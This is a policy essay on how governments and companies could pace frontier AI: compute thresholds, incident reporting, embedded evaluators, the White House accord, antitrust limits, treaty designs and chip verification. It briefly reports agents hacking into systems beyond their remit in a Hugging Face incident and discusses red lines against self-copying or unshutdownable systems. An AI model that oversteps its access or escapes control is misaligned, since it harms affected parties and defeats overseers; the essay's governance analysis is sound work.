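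Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The made-up training run described earlier, which uses 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days, would pass the EU threshold on its third day and the state threshold after about a month.

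Deadlines for reporting incidents vary more. New York will give developers 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI first connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July. If the attack had met the legal definitions, the deadline would have been 23 July under New York's rule and 4 August under California's.

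Companies can also obey a disclosure law without disclosing much. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. He expects that a company such as xAI or Meta could easily game any required risk report. Officials with the power to test models would depend less on what companies choose to write.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to examine a model directly, including its source code, or appoint outside experts to do so. Chinese officials test models before public launch, but they look largely for political and other forbidden content, which reveals little about whether a model could escape control. China's newer rules on human-like AI services, in force since July, are about effects on users.

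Federal testing of AI models in the United States is voluntary. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June lets the government examine the security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if developers agree (Newsday, 2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also provides for classified benchmarks. Keeping benchmarks secret is useful because developers can train a model to pass a published test. But the government also kept the review framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. Foreign governments would want this too, since they could hardly rely on American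 tests without knowing the procedure.

In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A treaty partner would therefore have good reason to prefer a reporting rule passed by Congress.

### Stopping and penalising

The European Commission can force a model off the EU market, but it cannot stop an American company from training that model in Texas. The AI Act also generally does not cover research and testing before release. China's main rules on generative AI exempt companies that do not offer their models to the public in mainland China. These laws largely do not cover a model that a company uses only to help build its successor. California requires developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, but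 state officials cannot order them to stop. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal evaluation, so a ban on releasing the model would not have prevented it.

China's government has more power over its AI companies than its AI rules suggest. In July 2021, regulators ordered app stores to remove the app of Didi, a ride-hailing company, days after it listed its shares in New York against their wishes. A year later they fined it about $1.2 billion. So a Chinese AI developer would probably obey an informal request to stop training. But officials can make and withdraw such requests quietly, and a foreign government would struggle to find out whether one still applied.

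American state fines are small relative to a large AI developer's revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would earn back a $1 million fine in under 11 minutes. The EU's fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost the same company $1.5 billion, but even that may be too little to deter a violation that brings a large lead. If secret training were worth $2 billion to a company and it had a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. Personal liability for executives, or losing the right to train large models, might deter more than a fine.

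### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers with lasting, employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, while keeping export controls in place. Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in this order. He also wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

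In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises what they would require:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
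3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **Speed limits on self-improvement.** A powerful new model would have to wait before helping to build its successor.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

These principles would fill most of the gaps in American law, including the gap for models used only inside a company. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Even if AI could complete the research instantly, Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds of self-improvement a year. A legal wait of 60 days would allow at most six, and a wait of 90 days would allow four. But a waiting period does not limit how much a model improves in each round, so it would work best alongside the safety thresholds.

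Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that an agency could extend the waiting period set by law, and that Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse. Anthropic exempts safety work from its hold.

Amodei and thezvi both want a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and neither wants compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. A White House legislative framework (2026), which Congress has not enacted, would instead override state AI laws and create no new regulator. If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, the federal government would be less able to keep an international promise than it is now. Drafting details also matter. For example, *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* defines affiliates to include companies under common control, which could stop a developer from avoiding a rule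 by training through a sister company.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, instead criticizes Amodei for writing pages about keeping AI under control without discussing how to control the officials who could switch it off. He also argues that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. His worry about officials is reasonable, but legislators can limit a regulator by making stop orders expire after a few weeks unless the agency gives written reasons, and by letting companies appeal to a court.

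### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic began carrying out its promise on 15 October. Six METR employees received desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

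Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which both have less access than METR. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company lists four requirements for evaluators: expertise, independence (including no shares in the company), access that extends to training, and freedom to publish.

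METR's first major publication afterwards, from a separate review that had begun before the embedded team arrived, showed the value and limits of access. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. Outsiders could not have found this from published material. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

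Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. This is a real danger, since a report that helped rivals speed up would defeat its purpose. But it is a reason to withhold the evidence from the public, not from a government regulator, which could read it in secure facilities.

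OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more flexible. thezvi praises both commitments but thinks neither company has given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

### Why companies should not set their own pace

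Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the law requires banks to accept supervisors and backs this with heavy fines. He thinks voluntary evaluators would be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

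METR is less dependent on the companies it reviews than Arthur Andersen was on those it audited. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It has also published a conclusion that embarrassed Anthropic. Karpf's argument about staff is harder to answer. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects evaluators on much lower pay to apply there eventually, which would give them a reason to review the company leniently.

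Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs calls the arrangement "a pilot" and expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He would still rather have it than not, which seems right, because voluntary evaluators can find problems now and teach governments what access to demand. But a company that sets its own pace can change it when a rival catches up, so another government would be unwise to slow down in return for that company's promise. Amodei himself, quoted by thezvi, writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

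### The White House Accord of 29 September

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. The companies will also meet to set standards.

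The accord is better than much existing law in that its monitoring covers models "during training and deployment", and so applies before release. It also asks companies to make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, as happened at Hugging Face.

The weakness of the US AI accord is that each company judges its own compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Auditors check whether a company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what the controls are meant to do, so one with weak controls could pass. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories do not promise to publish the audits, send them to the government or slow down if they fail one. Board committees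 may also have little power at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI audits, so she has an interest in the answer, but without a licensing body almost anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. The accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". It is useful as a first draft of a law, but it gives Beijing very little evidence that Washington can control its companies.

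### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. EU law specifically prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", and Chinese law has a similar ban. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

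American courts may treat a slowdown agreed between AI companies like that agreement, even though the slowdown would be for safety and that agreement made cars dirtier. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and held that weighing competition against safety was a matter for Congress. Safety standards are easier to defend than a shared release date or a cap on compute, because companies can adopt them and still compete. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

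Government support exempts companies from federal antitrust law only if it takes the right legal form. State lawmakers asked companies in September to coordinate among themselves, but their request did not exempt the companies, and neither does Trump's signature on the accord. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend price-fixing by showing that government officials had approved of it.

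Governments and companies have several ways around the problem:

- A law can impose the same limit on each company separately, so that no agreement between rivals is necessary. Companies may lobby for such a law together.
- Congress can grant an exemption. Under the Defense Production Act, the government sponsored agreements among rival medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic and gave participants a defence against antitrust suits.
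- The Justice Department can state in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan. This is quicker, but customers and competitors can still sue for three times their losses.
- A company can slow down on its own and announce it, as Anthropic did. Rivals may follow, as long as they decide independently.

A law is the best option for a lasting slowdown, because it also binds companies that would not join an agreement. An exemption from US antitrust law could serve in the meantime, while Congress writes that law. The exemption would not protect companies from European or Chinese competition authorities, so an international slowdown would need similar measures in each major market.

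### Signs that a government is not ready

One practical test is whether an official could, within a week, demand access to a model that no customer has used and order the company to switch it off. The US federal government has no general law that would allow this, and the EU could do it only in limited cases. China probably could in practice. A government that fails this test cannot promise to slow automated AI research, however strict its rules on released models are. It also cannot promise foreign inspectors access to a company's labs, which proposals for whole-lab inspection require.

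Technical staff are just as necessary. Most US federal employees earn less than $200,000 a year, about half the entry-level salary that Karpf cites. An agency without its own experts would have to rely on the company to interpret the test results. Higher pay scales for a small group of specialists would help, as would a ban on taking a job with a company soon after evaluating it.

A government should also worry if companies can choose and dismiss their evaluators. It could instead approve the evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers, and let companies object only through an appeal. The main American regulator of national banks already funds its examiners through fees on the banks. Even with these protections, someone must act on what evaluators find. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023.

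## Deciding what the rule limits, at what threshold and until when

A government that can give orders to its AI companies still has to decide what to order. Most people who want limits worry about what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A rule therefore has to either limit something measurable in advance or take effect only after tests reveal a danger.

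### What a rule can limit

Most proposals limit training compute. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that they usually treat compute as a first filter, since models that take more compute to train tend to be more capable. A compute cap covers every large training run, whether or not the developer expects a dangerous result, but it doesn't cover improvements from better algorithms, distillation, or letting a finished model work on each question for longer. Outsiders can estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they run, but the parties have to agree on what counts. For example, if a company uses 10^25 FLOP for further post-training of an existing model, a rule that counts only pre-training misses all of it.

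A limit on the number of chips in one place applies before anyone trains a model. It restricts the capacity to train or run large models, but not what the owner does with that capacity, so permitted data centres still need rules on use. Larger clusters are easier for outsiders to find. In a draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues judge that 100,000 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, are easy to find in one place and that 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

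A rule based on tests most directly targets the dangerous abilities people fear. It catches a small, cheap model that turns out to be dangerous, which a compute cap would miss. But it applies only once the model exists, and it misses any ability that nobody tested for or that the model concealed. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model without the tested ability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that has it may still be harmless. For example, a model that answers biology questions correctly may be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would design tests by starting with evidence that would convince sceptical policymakers. One example is a randomised trial of whether novices succeed with the model's help, though such a trial would be slow.

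Outsiders need access to a model to test it, unless the developer has published its weights. OpenAI's leaders would rely mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A tester with access can calculate it precisely on an agreed text, but it shows only indirectly what harm the model could do.

Limiting automated AI R&D would directly target the acceleration of AI progress, including progress from better algorithms that need little extra compute. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's warning that models which speed up AI progress could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation" of other powerful models. However, the limit would miss dangerous models built without automated research, and compliance would be harder to observe than with any other limit because most of the evidence is inside the company. OpenAI reports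 that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on coding agents, at the prices customers pay. For the researcher at the 90th percentile, the figure was over $7,000. These figures show heavy use, but they don't measure how many research decisions people still make or how much faster the models improve.

Measurements of that speed have differed. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an Institute for Progress report (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), cites Anthropic's own benchmarks, which put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, and Epoch's, which showed no recent acceleration in AI generally as of August. If a rule had required companies to slow down when progress accelerated, the choice of benchmark could have decided whether it applied. METR's later assessment of Anthropic relied on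 internal data, so a trigger of this kind would need evaluators inside the companies.

A limit on release is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a company has put a model on sale. It guards against misuse by customers and, if it covers the weights, against their publication, which nobody can reverse. It does not address theft of the model or anything the company does with it in-house, including automated research.

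### Five designs

Each of these designs chooses a different point at which developers have to stop:

| Design | What it limits | When it applies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Training compute, groups of chips and some research | From the start | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Development above a compute threshold | When the risk is unacceptable | A network of AI safety institutes |
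| Coordinated pausing | Dangerous models and similar ones | When a model fails a test | Developers, an auditor or a regulator |
| Institute for Progress | The riskiest automated AI R&D | When a company crosses a threshold | Governments and companies, using guidelines written in advance |
| Red lines | Particular uses and behaviours | From the start | Governments, by agreement |

### A halt with fixed limits

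The main limits in the MIRI draft are:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Any training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility.

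The cap of 10^24 FLOP is low. The 100-day training run in the earlier example used 350 times as much, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the cap by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, because many have public weights that nobody can recall.

The limit on chips makes the limit on compute harder to evade. At half their top speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so a banned run on a small, undeclared group of chips would be very slow. At the same speed, a data centre with 100,000 of these chips could finish a banned run in under three hours, which is why the draft requires continuous monitoring.

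The research limits cover work on better ways to train general-purpose models, spreading training over many sites, and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues argue that without these limits, capabilities would keep growing under any compute cap. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal, and the technical body could exempt even very large training runs for uses it considers safe.

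The line between general and specific research will be hard to draw. A method that halves the cost of training a model to read X-rays may work just as well on a chatbot, and its inventor may not know this until someone tries it. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The research restriction seems the most likely of their limits to catch harmless work, but the compute cap would not stay effective for long without it.

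The draft also relies on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models could do little to advance AI research themselves. That assumption is less safe at the end of 2026, when Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. A ban on training leaves today's models running, and someone breaking the research ban could use them to look for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and warned that monitoring would become harder, perhaps impossible, the longer governments let capabilities grow.

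### Rules that wait for a danger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that would place models above a compute threshold under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the company's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A developer that kept passing its audits could keep building larger models, so the treaty is closer to a licensing system than to a halt.

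The compute threshold can be fairly rough, because a harmless model that crosses it only faces an inspection. Deciding what is "unacceptable" is much harder. Institutes from rival countries would have to apply the word to each other's companies, and China does not belong to the existing network. Some of the treaties that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed reduce the need for such judgements by adding fixed limits at higher levels of compute. In Tolga Bilge's version, only a joint international laboratory may train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody may train one above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

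In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI base their scheme on test results:

1. **Test.** Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. **Pause.** If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
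3. **Coordinate.** Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. **Investigate.** The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. **Resume.** Work starts again once the models meet certain safety thresholds.

The scheme could be voluntary, with public pressure as the only sanction. Developers could also sign an agreement or hire the same auditor, or governments could require the scheme by law.

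Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a capability must be and which models count as similar. A narrow reading of "similar" could let every rival continue, while a broad one could stop the whole industry because of one company's result. Their scheme also gives companies a reason not to test thoroughly, since failing a test stops work on their own best model. A shared auditor would reduce that temptation and could warn other developers without the companies having to negotiate.

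Fist and colleagues propose limiting only automated AI R&D. Experts would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to bring severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips into safety research, defences against AI-assisted attacks, or running and applying existing models. They argue that this need not slow innovation overall, and that AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

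Fist and colleagues give examples of possible thresholds, though they stress that these are not proposals. One is an AI system that finds a practical way to break a widely used form of encryption. Another is a series of incidents in which misaligned AI systems together cause a certain amount of harm. Such events would be hard to dispute, but they would come late. Once a model has found a way to break the encryption that protects bank transfers, pausing research does not undo the discovery. A limit on how much models improve in a given time would give earlier warning, but it would lead to more arguments about measurement.

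Moving resources may also slow a company less than it seems to, because chips that run existing models earn money the company can spend on training the next model once the restriction ends. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of their report, Fist and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They therefore want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to write guidelines now without committing anyone to follow them. Having guidelines ready would save time in an emergency, but another country could not rely on them being followed.

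### Prohibitions without thresholds

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree to ban certain uses of AI and certain kinds of AI systems. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched it in September 2025 and set a deadline of the end of 2026. Their examples include letting AI launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and building systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot shut down. In early December 2026, governments were nowhere near such an agreement.

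Red lines are easy to explain and don't become outdated as algorithms improve, but they need definitions before anyone can enforce them. If an agent in a security test copies itself to a rented computer because a tester gave it careless instructions, officials could disagree about whether the developer has broken the rule. Most of the examples also concern uses and behaviours. A developer could respect them while advancing as fast as before, so red lines would work better alongside a slowdown than in place of one.

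### How a fixed cap ages

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. An explosion of that size is as powerful now as it was then, but a fixed amount of compute produces better models every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, after three years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 27 times as much compute at the start.

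The rate could rise if AI systems speed up the search for better algorithms, so the table also shows a made-up sixfold rate:

| Years after the start | What 10^24 FLOP is worth at a threefold rate | What it is worth at a sixfold rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.16 × 10^26 |

At the threefold rate, a legal training run would be equivalent to one above the EU's reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP after just over two years. At the sixfold rate, it would pass the equivalent of California's 10^26 FLOP threshold during the third year.

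To keep capability steady for three years, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP at the threefold rate, or 4.6 × 10^21 at the sixfold rate. A group of 16 H100s could perform 4.6 × 10^21 operations in a little over three days, and the MIRI draft does not monitor runs that small. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. This is largely why they want to restrict research.

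The threefold estimate is an average for language models, and progress is uneven. Some improvements may help large training runs more than small ones, and a low cap would then stay effective longer than the table suggests.

The first cap can matter more than the exact rate. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would set the threshold at 10^21 FLOP and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25. The second threshold is 10,000 times the first, a gap equal to more than eight years of progress at threefold a year. A very low cap protects against surprises for longer but covers many more harmless projects.

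### Ways to revise the cap

Miotti and Wasil want governments to meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who have studied compute thresholds, suggest reviewing it as often as every couple of months. At the threefold rate, the compute allowed under the cap becomes three times as effective between yearly reviews, but only about 20% more effective in two months. Governments can hardly negotiate six times a year, so reviews that frequent would mean leaving most decisions to experts.

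The MIRI draft does this. Its technical body can test models trained below the cap, which would show what a given amount of compute now achieves. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can change the cap at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either country could therefore end an emergency cut by withholding approval.

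The parties could instead agree from the start on an automatic schedule, under which the cap falls to a third of its previous level each year unless they jointly decide otherwise. A country that wanted a looser cap would then have to persuade the other. The schedule would be too strict if progress slowed and too lax after a sudden advance like the transformer. The best arrangement is probably to combine it with an emergency power to cut the cap further. The schedule would handle ordinary progress without a new agreement each time, and the emergency power could be used after sudden advances.

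### When the rule starts

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for signs of danger, because developers cannot tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model. They add that once one exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train other models. Fist and colleagues would wait until a threshold is reached, because slowing down could delay economic growth and cures for diseases, and the danger may never appear.

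A trigger also makes it easier for sceptics to sign. Someone who thinks explosive automated research is impossible gives up little by promising to slow down if it happens.

This works only if the parties notice in time that the trigger has been reached. Suppose the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, and the parties need eight months to confirm a result, agree that it counts and give the orders. By then the models could handle tasks four times as long. To stop at tasks of 40 hours, the parties would have to set the trigger at 10 hours.

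A fixed starting date avoids arguments about test results, but it encourages developers to finish their largest training runs beforehand. Under the MIRI draft, the training ban would apply as soon as the treaty entered into force, but countries would have 120 days to locate their chips and move them into declared facilities, which is long enough for a secret 100-day run.

### When the rule ends

The choice of ending matters most when the parties disagree about whether it is safe to continue.

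A fixed term ends on a set date, like the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. It is easy to understand, and companies can plan around it, but they can also prepare to resume as soon as it ends. If training stopped for three years while research kept making it three times as efficient each year, the same chips could then train a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute before the pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a long series of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, and the United States resumed its own within weeks.

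A safety test ends the rule when there is enough evidence that work can continue. Alaga and Schuett take this approach, although they leave the thresholds to others. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their halt:

- a research field with a record, over several years, of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend);
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence;
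- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring.

World leaders could also require progress on unemployment and the concentration of power. These conditions are sensible, but they have no numerical thresholds and don't appear in the treaty's articles.

A rule can also last until the parties vote to end it. The MIRI draft has no end date, with a review conference every three years. Both the United States and China must agree to any amendment, so either could keep the halt in place indefinitely. A country may leave on 12 months' notice, but would have to give up its large groups of AI chips first.

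A rule with an automatic lapse ends unless the parties renew it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required a conference after 25 years to decide how long to extend it, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Twenty-five years would be far too long to wait for a decision about an AI rule, but a term of two or three years would give every party a regular chance to ask what the rule had achieved.

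### A permanent ban or a premature restart

The ban on commercial whaling supports the fear that a temporary AI halt would become permanent. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling from 1986 and to review the decision by 1990. The ban is still in force. Lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes, and many members now oppose whaling however large whale populations are. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. An AI halt could also become permanent if the people who judge whether its safety conditions have been met would never accept more powerful AI, or if a requirement for "consensus" let a small group of sceptics block any restart.

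Genetic engineering shows that a pause can end well. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year, agreed on precautions, and allowed most of the work to resume. Biologists could contain their experiments with better laboratories and weakened bacteria, but no one has comparable precautions for superintelligence, so a short AI pause might end with the main problem unsolved. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they would prepare for one lasting decades in case alignment turns out to be very hard.

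How long a halt should last depends on how much each extra year reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would be 200 times as bad as losing a year of AI progress. Another year of waiting is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. If safety research lowers it by 3 points in the first year, 1 in the second and 0.3 in the third, the halt should last two years. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations would consider a catastrophe far more than 200 times as bad and continue the halt for longer, while someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely would never start one.

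Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would mean giving up useful capabilities, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and losing the American lead. Patients might also die of diseases that a more capable model could have helped to cure. However, doctors and companies could go on finding uses for existing models, and under the MIRI draft developers could still build specialised ones. The losses would probably grow as existing models ran out of new uses and fell further behind what developers might have built.

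If only the United States and China decide when a halt ends, no voting rule can guard against both ending it too early and never ending it. Either country can make the halt permanent if both must agree to end it, or restart the race if both must agree to renew it. Independent scientists could judge whether the safety conditions had been met, provided both governments had agreed in advance to accept their verdict. The parties could also lift the limits in steps, for example by tripling the cap and testing the new models before tripling it again. Restarting too early would then do less damage, and people who feared a permanent ban would see the limits begin to loosen.

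## Checking that other countries comply

A limit on training means little to a rival government that cannot tell whether anyone obeys it. Verification is the means by which one party to an agreement checks that the others keep it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, start from a system of declarations in which each country reports its large data centres and what it uses them for. Inspectors then have to confirm four things:

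1. The declared work happened as described.
2. It obeyed the rule.
3. The declared data centres did nothing else of any size.
4. The country has no large data centres that it did not declare.

A cheating government would exploit whichever check is weakest. Suppose inspectors would notice a false description of a training run 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time. The government would hide a data centre, and inspectors would catch it 30% of the time, even if they improved their detection of false descriptions from 95% to 99%.

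### Counting the chips

Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas an advanced AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and comes from one of a handful of factories. Inspectors could get production records from the chipmakers, compare them with what each country has declared, and track chips from the factory until they are destroyed. The inspectors would learn how many chips exist and who owns them, but not what the chips are being used for.

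Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips on a country's list instead of every chip. If 1% of the listed chips are missing from their declared locations, inspectors who ask to see 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If 0.1% are missing, they need to ask for about 3,000 to have the same chance. The sample size needed hardly depends on the length of the list. But sampling cannot find chips that were never listed, so inspectors also need the chipmakers' own records.

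No international register of AI chips exists, and the best public totals come from analysts. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing its revenue by estimated prices, and Huawei's by combining outside analysts' figures. Epoch checks its model against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, who has said that the company sold 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China up to October 2025. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is about 8% above his Hopper total and 15% below his Blackwell total.

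Inspectors with access to company records should do much better than that for new chips. Chips sold before a register existed are harder to trace. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, adds that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a strict agreement would have to count those too or limit what they can do.

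### What a counting error could hide

A chip capable of 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of that speed. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore need about 3,200 such chips for 90 days. If inspectors could count a stock of 10 million chips only to within 1%, the 100,000 chips in doubt could do about 31 of these runs at once.

The real stock is larger. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which roughly 12 to 16 million were operating. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the example's chip is a fair stand-in. The table shows how many 90-day runs the chips in doubt could do at once if the count were wrong by 1%, or by the 15% of Epoch's Blackwell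 estimate:

| Size of run | Chips needed for 90 days | Runs possible with 1% in doubt (200,000 chips) | Runs possible with 15% in doubt (3 million chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 622 | 9,331 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 62 | 933 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 6 | 93 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 0 | 9 |

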